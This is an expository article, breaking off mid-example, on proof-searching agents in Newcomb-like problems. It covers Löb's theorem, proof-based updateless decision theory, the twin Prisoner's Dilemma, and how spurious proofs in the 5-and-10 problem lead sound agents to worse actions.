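# Proof-searching agents in Newcomb-like problems: how sound reasoning can lead to bad choices

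## Newcomb's problem, formal proof and agents that know their own code

A proof-searching agent is a computer program that chooses between actions by searching for formal proofs of statements of the form "if I take action a, the payoff is u". It can read its own source code and the source code of the world around it. The search takes far too long for practical use, but the agent serves as a model of a reasoner that is part of the world it reasons about, and it is simple enough that one can prove things about its behaviour. Contributors to the web forum LessWrong and researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) developed much of the theory from 2010 onwards. A recurring problem in this work is that such an agent can take the worse of two actions even when its formal system proves only truths and it makes no errors in its proofs.

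### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard test case in 1960 but never published it. Benford (2010), who wrote several papers with him, recalls that Newcomb discussed it at length with the philosopher Robert Nozick, among others. Nozick introduced it to philosophers in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969).

In Newcomb's problem, a being with an excellent record of predicting people's choices sets out two boxes. Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, give the usual amounts of $1,000 in a transparent box and either $1 million or nothing in an opaque box. The chooser may take the opaque box alone or take both. The being has already predicted the choice, and it put $1 million in the opaque box if it expected the chooser to take only that box, or left it empty if it expected the chooser to take both.

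| | Predicted: opaque box only | Predicted: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Takes opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The case for two-boxing is that the contents can no longer change, and taking both boxes pays $1,000 more whether the opaque box is full or empty. The case for one-boxing is that one-boxers nearly always leave with $1,000,000 and two-boxers with $1,000. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, one-boxers average $900,000 and two-boxers $101,000, and one-boxers average more at any accuracy above 50.05%. Nozick remarked that almost everyone finds the answer obvious, but that people divide about evenly over what it is. Benford reports that Newcomb would have taken only the opaque box.

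Decision theorists have not settled the matter either. Causal decision theory rates an act only by what it causes, and recommends taking both boxes. Evidential decision theory rates an act by the expected payoff given that the agent does it, and recommends taking one. The dispute covers all Newcomb-like problems, in which the payoff depends on both the act and a prediction or copy of the decision. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) uses the example of a Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical deterministic programs. Each program gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect; if only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. A program that follows causal decision theory assigns a fixed probability p to the other program cooperating, calculates an expected payoff of 2p for cooperating and 2p + 1 for defecting, and defects. Because the programs are identical,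 both defect and get 1, when each would have got 2 if they had cooperated.

Many decision theorists accept this result and call defection rational, but Soares and Fallenstein do not. Researchers who study proof-searching agents generally agree with them and score an agent by the payoff that the whole set-up returns. Readers who think two-boxing is rational will disagree with that standard, but the logical difficulties below do not depend on it.

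### The problem as a program

*What a reduction of “could” could look like*, a LessWrong post of 2010, and its successor of 2011, *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, both turn Newcomb's story into a few lines of code. (UDT is updateless decision theory, the view that one should choose the policy whose adoption by one's algorithm has the best consequences. A halting oracle is an imaginary device that reports whether a given program ever stops.) Slightly rewritten, the code looks like this, with 1 standing for "opaque box only" and 2 for "both boxes":

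```
def U():
    prediction = A()
    opaque = 1000000 if prediction == 1 else 0
    act = A()
    if act == 1:
        return opaque
    return opaque + 1000
```

A() is the agent and U() is the world, which returns the agent's payoff. The predictor is now a single line that runs the agent and checks its output. Since A() takes no input and uses no randomness, both calls to A() return the same number, so only two of the four entries in the table can occur, the million and the thousand. The argument for two-boxing compared entries within a column, but each column now has only one possible entry.

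Anyone can read two facts off this program. Put 1 in place of both calls and U() returns 1,000,000; put 2 in place of both and it returns 1,000. In symbols:

- A() = 1 → U() = 1,000,000
- A() = 2 → U() = 1,000

Neither derivation uses the code inside A(). If the predictor runs a rewritten copy of the agent under another name, each derivation also needs a proof that the copy and the original return the same value. The short program doesn't cover a predictor that is fallible or one that reasons about the agent without running it.

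U() and A() have no parameters, so each is a single fixed number. A deterministic program in a deterministic world will take exactly one action, so Soares and Fallenstein ask what it means to talk about what would happen if it took another.

### Conditionals with a false "if"

Formal arithmetic has one kind of "if … then", the material conditional. P → Q is false only when P is true and Q is false, so it is true whenever P is false, whatever Q is. This looks odd for single statements, but general statements need it. "For every n, if 4 divides n, then 2 divides n" is true, so each of its instances must be true, including "if 4 divides 3, then 2 divides 3".

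The same holds for proofs. Given a proof of "not P", one can assume P, reach a contradiction, and derive Q, because anything follows from a contradiction. So a proof of "not P" yields a proof of P → Q for every Q.

Suppose A() returns 1. Then "A() = 2 → U() = 1,000" is true, and so are "A() = 2 → U() = 0" and "A() = 2 → U() = 1,000,000,000". The 2011 post gives the example that, in a deterministic universe, it is true that a different choice would have made Santa appear. The agent needs a logical counterfactual, which is a claim about what would follow if a program returned an output that it does not in fact return. Under such a claim, only one of the three figures would be right. Soares and Fallenstein wrote in 2014 that no satisfactory theory of such claims existed.

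A comment under the 2010 post shows that an agent can choose badly by relying on true conditionals. In the example, a world pays 1,000 for action 1 and 5 for action 2. The agent receives two statements, "A() = 1 → U() = 1" and "A() = 2 → U() = 5", and picks the action with the larger number. It takes action 2 and gets 5, which is 995 less than action 1 would have paid. Both statements are nevertheless true, the second because the agent took action 2 and got 5, and the first because the agent did not take action 1.

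Requiring proof is stricter than requiring truth, because a proof must start from the axioms and the source code. Whether this is strict enough depends on what a formal system can prove about the agent that uses it.

### Consistent and sound

A formal system consists of axioms and rules of inference, and a machine can check whether any text is a proof in it. The standard system for the natural numbers is Peano arithmetic, or PA. Its axioms cover zero, the successor of a number, addition and multiplication. They also include infinitely many induction axioms, one for each property that the language can express. The induction axiom for a property is that if 0 has it, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it.

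PA can also express claims about programs. Logicians assign code numbers to formulas, to proofs and to runs of programs, and "A() returns 1" becomes the claim that some number codes a complete run of A() that ends in 1. If an ordinary program stops, PA can prove what it returns, because the proof only has to retrace the run.

A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. It is sound if everything it proves is true. A sound system is consistent, since a statement and its negation cannot both be true, but a consistent system can be unsound.

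Con(PA) is the arithmetical sentence "no number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in PA". By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA does not prove Con(PA) if PA is consistent. Adding the negation of Con(PA), "PA is inconsistent", to PA as a new axiom therefore gives a consistent theory, because if the new theory led to a contradiction, PA alone could refute the axiom and so prove Con(PA). The new theory is also unsound, because the added axiom is false. Solovay (2004), in *PA is consistent*, gave this example on a logicians' mailing list to someone who wondered whether a consistent theory can prove a false sentence. He added that a reader who doubts the consistency of PA can run the same argument with a much weaker system of arithmetic.

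A blog post from Oxford University Press (2016) uses another odd property of the theory, here called T, to distinguish truth from consistency. Adding the true statement "T is consistent" to T produces a contradiction, but adding the false statement "T is inconsistent" does not. The contradiction arises because T contains PA, so the consistency of T would imply the consistency of PA, which T refutes.

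An agent needs only part of full soundness. The entry *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a weaker property called 1-consistency. Roughly, a system is 1-consistent if it proves no false statement of the form "there is a number such that …", where a machine can check the condition that follows. "A() returns 1" has this form for an ordinary program. "PA is inconsistent" also has this form, and T proves it even though it is false, so T isn't 1-consistent.

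Unsoundness and inconsistency are easy to confuse. The 2011 post on the halting oracle considers a system that proves the agent will not take a certain action, which the agent then takes. The post originally concluded that the system would be inconsistent, but a reader pointed out that the right word was "unsound". The system has proved something false, but to be inconsistent it would also have to prove that the agent does take the action. It cannot do this by simply retracing the agent's run, because the agent consults an oracle.

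### Worlds in which arithmetic is inconsistent

A model of PA is a structure in which all of PA's axioms hold. The ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on form the standard model, but there are others. Every consistent theory has a model, so PA plus "PA is inconsistent" has a model M. Some element p of M satisfies the formula for "p codes a proof of 0 = 1".

This p cannot be an ordinary number, because PA proves, for each ordinary number, that it does not code such a proof. So besides the ordinary numbers, M must contain "infinite" elements larger than all of them, and p is one of these.

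Pruss (2025), in *Some stuff about models of PA+~Con(PA)*, asks what sort of proof p could code. PA can prove the consistency of any finite list of its own axioms, so no such list will give a contradiction in M. The list that p draws on must therefore be non-standard too, and Pruss shows that some items on it are infinitely long, so they are not even formulas, let alone axioms of PA. Con(PA) is true in the standard model and false in M largely because different things satisfy the definition of "axiom of PA" in the two models.

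M contains no contradiction. The sentence 0 = 1 is false in M, as it is in every model of PA, but "PA proves 0 = 1" is true in M, and so is "PA proves P" for every sentence P. This matters for any program whose behaviour depends on what PA proves. For example, a program with an oracle for provability in PA might return 2 if PA proves 0 = 1, and 1 otherwise. Assuming that PA is consistent, this program returns 1, but in M it returns 2.

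### Provability and Löb's theorem

Logicians write □P for "PA proves P", or more exactly for the arithmetical sentence "some number codes a proof of P in PA". *A primer on provability logic*, written for people who study agents of this kind, explains that boxes can be nested, so □□P means "PA proves that PA proves P". If ⊥ stands for a contradiction such as 0 = 1, Con(PA) can be written as ¬□⊥.

Three rules govern the box. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* credits them to the logician Martin Löb:

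1. If PA proves P, then PA proves □P.
2. PA proves □(P → Q) → (□P → □Q).
3. PA proves □P → □□P.

A fourth candidate, □P → P ("if PA proves P, then P"), is true for every P, given that PA is sound, but PA cannot prove it for every P. For example, PA cannot prove □⊥ → ⊥, which is equivalent to ¬□⊥, the statement Con(PA).

Löb found out exactly when PA can prove it. In 1952 Leon Henkin had asked about sentences that are equivalent to their own provability: are they provable? Löb's answer, three years later, covers much more:

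**Löb's theorem.** If PA proves □P → P, then PA proves P.

So PA can vouch for its own proofs of P only where it already proves P. The argument uses a sentence B that refers to itself, and Gödel's diagonal lemma guarantees that such a sentence exists:

B ↔ (□B → P)

Assume that PA proves □P → P. Then, working inside PA:

1. □B → □(□B → P), from the definition of B with rules 1 and 2.
2. □B → (□□B → □P), from step 1 by rule 2.
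3. □B → □P, because rule 3 supplies □□B.
4. □B → P, from step 3 and the assumption.
5. B, because step 4 is exactly what B is equivalent to.
6. □B, from step 5 by rule 1.
7. P, from steps 4 and 6.

With ⊥ for P the theorem gives back Gödel's: if PA proved its own consistency, it would prove a contradiction.

Löb's theorem applies to programs that search for proofs about their own behaviour. Consider a program that lists the proofs of PA one by one, returns 1 if it finds a proof that it returns 1, and otherwise runs forever. This program stops, although that isn't obvious from its code. Let P be the statement that the program returns 1. PA can verify from the code that if there is a proof of P, then P is true. This is □P → P, so by Löb's theorem PA proves P, and the program finds the proof and returns 1. In the same way, an agent that acts on proofs about itself can take an action because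 it finds a proof that it will, whether or not the action is a good one.

### What the agent does not yet know about itself

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about a statement that logic settles but that the reasoner has neither proved nor refuted. For example, the definition of pi fixes every digit, including those so far out that nobody has computed them, and finding them requires no observation of the world. Someone who has to bet on such a digit before computing it can still sensibly give each of the ten possibilities a probability of one tenth.

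*A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems* (Altair, 2013) describes a case closer to Newcomb's. Mayan engineers and Chinese cartographers, who have no contact with each other, each build a calculating device and set it to multiply 758,439 by 990,452. Before either device finishes, an onlooker who has not done the calculation thinks the third digit of the product is equally likely to be odd or even. The Chinese device then shows an odd third digit. If both devices work, the Mayan one must also show an odd third digit, although there is no causal connection between them. The two calls to A() in Newcomb's program are related in the same way. A reasoner who is unsure what A() returns is unsure about both the prediction and the act, and can infer either one from the other.

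The agent is in this position because it has the code that determines what A() returns but is still working out the answer. Simulating itself in full would not help, because the simulated agent would reach the same point and start its own simulation. In a comment under the 2010 post, one reader describes decision making as "all about lack of logical transparency", meaning that a reasoner cannot see everything that follows from its axioms. A short proof about the agent's output may still exist, as it did for the program that searched for a proof of its own answer.

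How useful the agent's conditionals are depends on how much it has proved about its own action. Suppose it has a third option, walking away from both boxes, and has proved that it takes only the opaque box. It can then prove any payoff for taking both boxes or for walking away, because a material conditional is true whenever its antecedent is false. Conditional probabilities don't solve the problem. The probability of an outcome given an act is the probability of both together divided by the probability of the act, and Soares and Fallenstein point out that an accurate enough description of a deterministic world gives every untaken act probability zero. The probability of any outcome given an untaken act is therefore undefined.

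The agent may also have ruled out some actions without yet knowing which of the others it takes. If it has proved only that it does not walk away, its theorems about walking away are worthless, but a comparison between taking one box and taking two can still be sound. When there are only two actions, ruling one out is almost enough to know that the agent takes the other. The agent also needs a separate proof that it stops, because a program might return nothing.

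The agent's theorems are most useful in the remaining case, where it has ruled out no action. Suppose its system cannot prove A() ≠ a for any action a. Then it can prove at most one payoff for each action, because if it proved both A() = 1 → U() = 42 and A() = 1 → U() = 1,000,000, it could conclude A() ≠ 1, since U() cannot have two values. In Newcomb's problem, the proofs that come straight from the code of U() already give 1,000,000 for one box and 1,000 for two, so no other payoffs are provable. But for an ordinary program that stops, PA can always prove which actions the program does not take by retracing the run, so such an agent has ruled out nothing only in the sense that its search has not yet reached those proofs.

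## Turning a decision into a search for proofs

An agent that decides by collecting theorems about its own actions can be written in about ten lines of code. The idea goes back to Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), in which a decision algorithm has its own source code and a string of data with all its memories and observations, and must choose an output. Dai's answer relied on a component that works out what follows from each output. *Controlling Constant Programs* (Nesov, 2010) describes this component as an unspecified "mathematical intuition module". *What a reduction of "could" could look like*, by Vladimir Slepnev, replaces it with a search for formal proofs.

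### The procedure

A() goes through every text up to a maximum length N, picks out the valid proofs about what its actions pay, and returns the action with the highest payoff:

```
def A():
    best_action = default
    best_payoff = -infinity
    for text in all_texts_up_to_length(N):
        if text is a PA proof of "A() = a → U() = u" for some a, u:
            if u > best_payoff:
                best_action = a
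                best_payoff = u
    return best_action
```

The quoted statement mentions A(), the program that contains it. A program can obtain its own source code by quining, a standard technique in which one part of the program is a template for rebuilding the whole text.

There are finitely many texts up to length N, and a machine can check each one, so A() always stops. A() only examines proofs about U() and itself and runs neither program, so it avoids the endless regress that one reader of Slepnev's post expected, in which A() runs U(), U() runs A(), and so on. If A() finds no proof, Slepnev suggested a random action or zero. The version above returns a fixed default, which keeps A() deterministic.

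### Newcomb's problem

An intended proof proves an action's payoff using the structure of the problem, and does not depend on which action the agent takes. Both facts read off Newcomb's program earlier have such proofs. If A() = 1, then U() returns 1,000,000, and if A() = 2, it returns 1,000. The proofs assume the value of A() and use no other facts about it. They don't need a separate proof that A() stops, because "A() = 1" already means that A() stops and returns 1. They also stay short when N is large, because they don't trace A()'s search.

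If N is large enough, the agent finds both proofs and returns 1, and U() returns 1,000,000. The agent may also find other theorems about payoffs, but these can't change its choice. Let a be the action it returns and u the payoff recorded with that action. The statement A() = a → U() = u is a theorem, so it is true if PA is sound. Since the agent returned a, it follows that U() = u. The agent kept the highest payoff it found, so u is at least 1,000,000. U() never returns more than 1,000,000, so u is exactly that amount and the agent has taken one box.

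Slepnev called the reason this works "very weird". The agent uses both conditionals even though one has a false "if" part. Only the conditional for the action it returns has to be right, and the agent makes that conditional's "if" part true by taking the action.

The agent has its complete source code but doesn't discover that two-boxing is impossible for it. Suppose it found a proof of A() ≠ 2. A few more lines would turn this into a proof that two-boxing pays a billion dollars. If those lines fitted within N, the agent would take both boxes, and PA would have proved something false. The proof of A() ≠ 2 that retraces the agent's run has to go through every text up to length N, so it is far too long for the search. The agent also can't use the argument of the last two paragraphs to conclude that it one-boxes, because that argument assumes that PA is sound, or at least consistent, and PA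 cannot prove that.

### Keeping the choice rule out of the theory

In the discussion under the post, someone tried to write the whole decision as a list of axioms. One axiom was the rule of choice itself: if A() = a → U() = u, and A() = b → U() = v, and u is greater than v, then A() ≠ b. In Newcomb's problem this leads to a contradiction:

1. One-boxing pays 1,000,000 and two-boxing 1,000, so by the rule A() ≠ 2.
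2. Since A() ≠ 2, it is true that A() = 2 → U() = 1,000,000,000.
3. A billion is more than a million, so by the rule A() ≠ 1.

The agent now takes neither action, although another axiom requires it to take one. A participant replied that the rule for turning arguments into actions should be outside the theory in which the agent looks for arguments. Slepnev's program meets this condition. PA can represent the program's code, but the code only specifies what the agent does when it *finds* certain proofs. The axiom would make the agent respond to every *true* conditional, including the worthless ones.

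### Copies the agent has to find

An agent hardly needs proofs for the simple Newcomb program. It could replace the calls to A() with each action in turn, run the program each time and compare the results. When a reader pointed this out, Slepnev conceded that his procedure adds little when the calls are easy to see.

Nesov changes one line of the world program so that the predictor runs a program B(), which returns the same value as A() but need not otherwise resemble it. Substitution now fails because the agent sees only one call to A(). Changing that call's value from 1 to 2 adds $1,000 whatever B() returns, so the agent takes both boxes. B() also returns 2, and the payoff is $1,000.

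With the extra lemma A() = B(), the intended proofs work as before. Nobody has to tell the agent that B() is a copy or where in the world it runs. The code in the world can differ from the agent's own source code, as long as PA can prove that the two programs return the same value.

Nesov thinks a problem statement should not say where the agent's action enters. He gives a version in which the world takes the action as an input, while the predictor still runs B(). This makes it easy to treat the action as the only thing that depends on the decision. Nesov proposes putting A() back in place of the input, so that the world is again a program without inputs (a "constant program"), and then inferring every dependence from scratch. He calls this "ambient control" because the agent affects the result through any part of the world whose behaviour follows from its decision.

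Soares and Fallenstein compare proof search with an approach based on the diagrams that causal decision theorists use, in which arrows run from causes to effects. One can try to add a node for the agent's algorithm, with arrows to everything that depends on its output. Whoever draws the diagram must then recognise each copy of the algorithm, even one in another programming language or in deliberately obscure code. Proof search needs no diagram, because any proof of the payoff already contains the necessary facts about copies.

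This shifts the difficulty to the search for proofs. No general method can decide whether two arbitrary programs return the same value, so the agent takes account of a copy only if a suitable proof exists and the search reaches it. If the world depends only on the agent's output, the agent could avoid this problem by proving what payoff each fixed rule of behaviour would get in its place. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, grants that this would give correct payoffs, but uses only statements about A() itself because he wants to understand agents that recognise their own copies by deduction.

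### The twin Prisoner's Dilemma

Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, state the procedure in a form they call proof-based UDT. (A counterpossible is a conditional whose "if" part is logically impossible.) It tries the possible payoffs from best to worst and stops at the first success:

```
def A():
    for u in payoffs, best first:
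        for a in actions:
            if PA proves "A() = a → U() = u":
                return a
    return the first action
```

In the Dilemma between identical programs, the payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the actions are C (cooperate) and D (defect). The program goes through these steps:

1. It asks whether PA proves A() = C → U() = 3. PA does not, because a cooperating agent has a cooperating twin and gets 2.
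2. It asks whether PA proves A() = D → U() = 3. PA does not, because a defecting agent has a defecting twin and gets 1.
3. It asks whether PA proves A() = C → U() = 2. PA does, and the program returns C.

Steps 1 and 2 need more care, because a conditional with a false "if" part can have a proof that has nothing to do with the game. Suppose PA proved A() = C → U() = 3. The program would find the proof at once and return C, its twin would do the same, and the payoff would be 2, so PA would have proved a falsehood. The same reasoning applies to A() = D → U() = 3, where the payoff would be 1. So if PA is sound, neither statement has a proof, not even one unrelated to the game.

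The twins cooperate because their outputs are equal by construction. Slepnev had earlier found a way for two different programs to cooperate, which he published in *AI cooperation in practice* under the user name Cousin it. Each program searches for a proof of the statement P, that both programs return the same output, and cooperates if it finds one. The two may use different proof systems and different length limits. Both proof systems can prove from the code that if both programs find a proof of P, both cooperate, which makes P true. A version of Löb's theorem with limits on proof length then shows that P has a proof short enough for both to find, so they cooperate.

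These programs never compare payoffs, and Slepnev thought the result depended on that. An agent that maximises its payoff cooperates only if it finds no proof of a higher payoff for defecting. To predict its cooperation, the other program would have to prove that the agent will find no such proof, and the obvious way to do so assumes that the agent's formal system is consistent. Slepnev saw no way to extend the method to a Dilemma with slightly unequal payoffs. He also doubted that anyone would find one general procedure for all games, because running it against itself would give a single "fair" answer to every bargaining problem.

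### What the designer has to choose

**The formal system.** PA is enough for worlds as simple as these. A stronger system, such as set theory or PA with Con(PA) as an extra axiom, proves more payoffs, but the designer then relies on more axioms being sound. Soares and Fallenstein expect PA to fall short when other agents in the world are also searching for proofs about what this agent will do. In a world with real randomness, an action may have no single payoff for any system to prove.

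**A length limit or an oracle.** With a limit N on proof length, the agent is an ordinary program that would run on any computer, given enough time. But the search would take far too long, since 100 symbols give 10^2000 texts of length 1,000. Slepnev called the procedure "completely impractical" and suggested that a more realistic agent might check proofs supplied from outside, for example in books on game theory. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* also criticises the limit as a "magic constant", because the designer can't learn from the code of the world how large N must be. An agent needs no limit if it has a provability oracle, an idealised device that instantly determines whether a statement is provable in a given system. No computer can implement such a device, but Soares and Fallenstein accept this because they want a definition of the best choice, not a program to run.

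**The search order.** The designs differ in what they record and when they stop.

| Design | What it looks for | When it stops |
|---|---|---|
| *What a reduction of “could” could look like* | Every payoff provable within the limit | After all texts up to length N |
| Soares and Fallenstein | The best payoff provable for any action | At the first success, trying the best payoffs first |
| Benson-Tilsen | One payoff for each action | When each action has a payoff |

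The order of the search doesn't matter, except in breaking ties, if an agent collects everything it can prove before it chooses. The tutorial *From halting oracles to modal logic* (2015) shows that an oracle makes this possible without a limit on proof length, provided that the lists of actions and payoffs are finite. The program queries the oracle about every pair of action and payoff, then takes the best. Benson-Tilsen's agent goes through a list of possible payoffs for each action and records the first one that PA can prove. If PA can prove more than one payoff for an action, the order of the list determines which one the agent uses.

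**Single actions or whole policies.** A policy assigns an action to each observation the agent might make. Soares and Fallenstein let A() return a policy, and illustrate the difference with a blackmail case. A researcher has the original source code of a wealthy trading program and can release a virus that will cost the researcher and the program $150 million each unless the program pays the researcher $100 million to stop it. The researcher releases the virus only when confident that the program will pay. A program that compares actions after seeing the virus will pay, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher can predict this, and so releases the virus.

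The search over policies starts with the best outcome, a loss of 0. It finds no proof that paying leads to 0, because a program that pays gets blackmailed. It does find a proof that refusing does, because the researcher foresees the refusal and never releases the virus, so it returns the policy of refusing. The benefit depends on the researcher's foresight. Against someone who releases the virus regardless, refusing costs $50 million more than paying. The number of policies also grows quickly, with more than a million for two actions and twenty possible observations.

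### The order in which proofs turn up

The agent can safely limit proof length if the limit is large enough to include the intended proofs, and can safely stop early if it has the right payoffs by then. In both cases the designer assumes that the agent will find the intended proofs before any others that could settle its choice. The proof checker doesn't ensure this, because it accepts every valid proof, including one that derives an action's payoff only from the fact that the agent does not take that action.

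## How true proofs lead the agent to the worse action

A spurious proof is a valid proof of "if I take a, the payoff is u" that works only because the agent does not take a. The standard example of the harm it can do is the 5-and-10 problem. The agent chooses between two actions, named here after what they pay:

```
def U():
    if A() == 5:
        return 5
    if A() == 10:
        return 10
```

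The agent knows this code and its own, and it cares only about the payoff. The intended proofs, which show that action 5 yields 5 and action 10 yields 10, are each a few lines long.

An agent that collects every theorem up to a generous length limit takes 10, for the same reason that it takes one box in Newcomb's problem. An agent that settles for one payoff per action is less secure. Benson-Tilsen's agent is of this kind: with the help of a provability oracle, it records the first provable payoff on each action's list, and then takes the action with the highest recorded payoff. Suppose the lists are these:

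- for action 5: 5, 0, 10
- for action 10: 0, 5, 10

With these lists the agent takes 5.

### The derivation, line by line

Benson-Tilsen's derivation, slightly condensed, has eight lines, and PA proves each one. The sign (∗) marks the lines that depend on the search order, and □ again means "PA proves".

1. A() = 5 → U() = 5
2. □(A() = 5 → U() = 5)
3. A() records the payoff 5 for action 5. (∗)
4. □(A() = 5) → □(A() ≠ 10)
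5. □(A() = 5) → □(A() = 10 → U() = 0)
6. □(A() = 5) → A() records the payoff 0 for action 10. (∗)
7. □(A() = 5) → A() = 5
8. A() = 5

Line 1 is an intended proof, read off the code of U(). Line 2 follows because, for any theorem of PA, PA can prove that the theorem has a proof. Line 3 follows from the agent's list for action 5. The list starts with 5, so the agent asks the oracle about 5 first, gets the answer yes, and stops.

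From line 4 on, the derivation works within PA and assumes that PA proves A() = 5. An agent returns only one action, so PA would also prove A() ≠ 10 (line 4). PA would then prove "A() = 10 → U() = u" for any u, and the derivation picks u = 0 (line 5). The list for action 10 starts with 0, so the agent would record 0 for that action (line 6). It would then compare 5 with 0 and take action 5 (line 7).

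Line 7 has the form □P → P, where P is the statement A() = 5, so Löb's theorem gives P without any assumption, which is line 8. PA proves that the agent takes 5, so it also proves that if the agent takes 10, it gets 0. The oracle confirms this when the agent queries it, and the agent takes 5.

The statements PA proves here are all true. The agent does take 5, so A() = 5 and A() ≠ 10 are true. "A() = 5 → U() = 5" is true because both of its parts are, and "A() = 10 → U() = 0" is true because its "if" part is false. PA also proves the intended statement, "A() = 10 → U() = 10", but the agent stops two places before it on the list. Reading further would not tell the agent which entry to believe, because PA proves that A() = 10 implies each of the three payoffs.

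The agent takes 5 because of a proof that exists only because it takes 5. Löb's theorem makes this apparently circular reasoning valid. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of the difficulties an agent faces when it is part of its own environment, adds that the error is stable, so the agent cannot correct it by thinking longer.

*Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, a 2009 LessWrong article, discusses an informal forerunner of the problem, an example from Gary Drescher in which action 7 is worth 7 and action 6 is worth 6. After working out the value of action 7, the agent reasons: "Suppose I choose action 6. I maximise utility, and I know of a choice worth 7, so action 6 must be worth at least 7." This argument is weaker than the eight lines above because it assumes that the agent always chooses well, and one could object that the agent has no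 right to assume this. The proof in PA uses only the agent's code and the order of its lists.

### What the agent has to know about its search

Lines 3 and 6 go from "a proof exists" to "the agent acts on that proof". The difference matters a lot in line 6, because if PA proves A() ≠ 10, it proves that action 10 yields 0, and also that it yields 5, 10 and a billion. The agent records only one of these payoffs. To conclude that the agent records 0, PA has to prove that it checks 0 before any other payoff.

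Benson-Tilsen points out that lines of this kind cannot always be available. If they were, a parallel derivation would prove A() = 10, and PA would be inconsistent. With the lists above, the parallel derivation fails because it needs a proof that the oracle answers no. If PA proves A() = 10, the agent records 5 for action 5, so it takes action 10 only if it records more than 5 for action 10. Since 0 is first on that list, PA would have to prove that the oracle answers no when the agent asks about 0. That answer would mean that some statement has no proof in PA. An inconsistent system proves everything, so proving that the oracle answers no would amount to proving Con(PA), which PA cannot do. PA can therefore prove that the oracle answers yes, but never that it answers no, which is why the first entry on each list has so much influence.

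*Issue with the 5 10 problem*, a question on LessWrong, objects to this part of the argument. The questioner suspects that people use "the agent proves P" to mean both that P is provable in the agent's theory and that the agent's own search finds a proof of P. Only a proof that the search finds affects what the agent does. The objection is right about what the derivation needs, and these eight lines do not apply to an agent if PA proves nothing about its search order. For an agent with an oracle and a fixed list, though, the two meanings coincide for the first payoff on the list, because the agent finds a proof of it whenever one exists. The questioner anticipates this reply and calls such an agent strange, since it has "basically been doomed to take at most $5". Another participant answers that the breakdown is "not at all inevitable", and that one usually has to change an algorithm before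 one can even test it for this fault.

Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that has no lists and still goes wrong. It spends a long time looking for proofs of "A() = 5 → U() = x, and A() = 10 → U() = y", where x and y can be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds one with x greater than y, it takes 5, and otherwise it takes 10. One would expect it to find no such proof. But let P be the statement "A() = 5 → U() = 5, and A() = 10 → U() = 0". If PA proves P and the search is long enough, the agent finds the proof and takes 5, which makes P true. PA can verify this from the code, so by Löb's theorem it proves P, and the agent takes 5. (Since the search is finite, a full proof needs a version of the theorem with limits on proof length.)

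The order in which this agent finds proofs doesn't matter, because every proof with x greater than y leads to action 5. The bias comes from the agent's rule, which is to take action 5 if it finds such a proof and action 10 otherwise. Demski and Garrabrant admit that they "slightly cheated" by building the agent this way. If an agent instead acts on any proof about both payoffs and tries short proofs first, it takes 10 in this simple world, because the intended proofs are so short.

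An agent design that seems cautious can behave like the rigged rule. In *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, a workshop note, Fallenstein (2013) considers a "meliorizer", an agent with a fallback action that it abandons only for something provably better. If its fallback is to take 10, the agent can prove that taking 10 pays 1, switch to 5, and so make the proof's conclusion true.

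Fallenstein also identifies a design that avoids this problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff had proposed an agent that takes an action only after proving that the action achieves a fixed goal, such as a payoff of at least 7. To take action 5, which pays 5, it would need a proof of "A() = 5 → U() ≥ 7". If it found one, it would take the action and receive only 5, making the proved statement false, so a sound system has no such proof. The agent never relies on a claim about an action that it does not take. It also never compares two actions, so someone must set a suitable target beforehand. If the target were 4, a proof that action 5 pays 5 would be enough for the agent to take it.

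### Payoffs that are spuriously high

A false "if" part implies high payoffs as readily as low ones, so the opposite error also seems possible. The LessWrong wiki entry *5-and-10* describes an agent that reasons that it will never choose 5, because ten is more than five. "I choose 5" is therefore false and implies any payoff, however large. Action 5 now looks best, so the agent chooses it.

If PA proved A() ≠ 5 and an agent that acts on proofs about itself responded by taking 5, PA would have proved a falsehood, which its soundness rules out. A proof that an action has a spuriously low payoff instead keeps the agent from taking that action, and the proof holds only because the agent doesn't take it. LessWrong's *Spurious Counterfactuals* defines a spurious counterfactual as a low evaluation of an action that is provable only because it is self-fulfilling.

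The searcher loses this protection when it evaluates some other program, since nothing the searcher does can then make the proof false. Soares and Fallenstein give an example with three actions, High, Med and Low, which pay 3, 2 and 1. Their procedure, which tries the best payoffs first, looks for the best action open to a program that always returns Low. PA proves that this program does not return Med, and so it proves that Med would pay 3. If the procedure considers Med before High, it names Med as the best action. This proof does not need Löb's theorem, because the program's code is so simple that PA can directly prove which actions it does not take.

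### A proof searcher that picks its proofs

The agents so far search for proofs themselves, but in Wei Dai's original design a separate component worked out the consequences of each action. In March 2012 Vladimir Slepnev, writing as cousin_it, used a formal example in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* to show that returning only valid proofs does not make such a component adequate. He credits Benja Fallenstein with first pointing out that spurious proofs endanger such agents, and others had asked for a formal example.

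In his example the agent receives a proof P from outside and checks it. If P is a valid proof that some action is best, the agent takes that action. Otherwise it decides by its own means. A proof about A(P) would have to contain a full description of itself, which would make it longer than it is. Slepnev therefore introduces a program Q() that produces the proof, so that the proof can refer to the short program instead of to its own text:

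```
def A(P):
    if P validly proves both of these, for some action a and payoff u:
           A(Q()) = a → U() = u
           A(Q()) ≠ a → U() ≤ u
        then return a
    otherwise decide by other means

def U():
    return 5 if A(Q()) == 1 else 10
```

The agent's standard of proof is stricter than in the 5-and-10 examples. It must prove both what utility action a yields and that it gets no more than that if it takes any other action.

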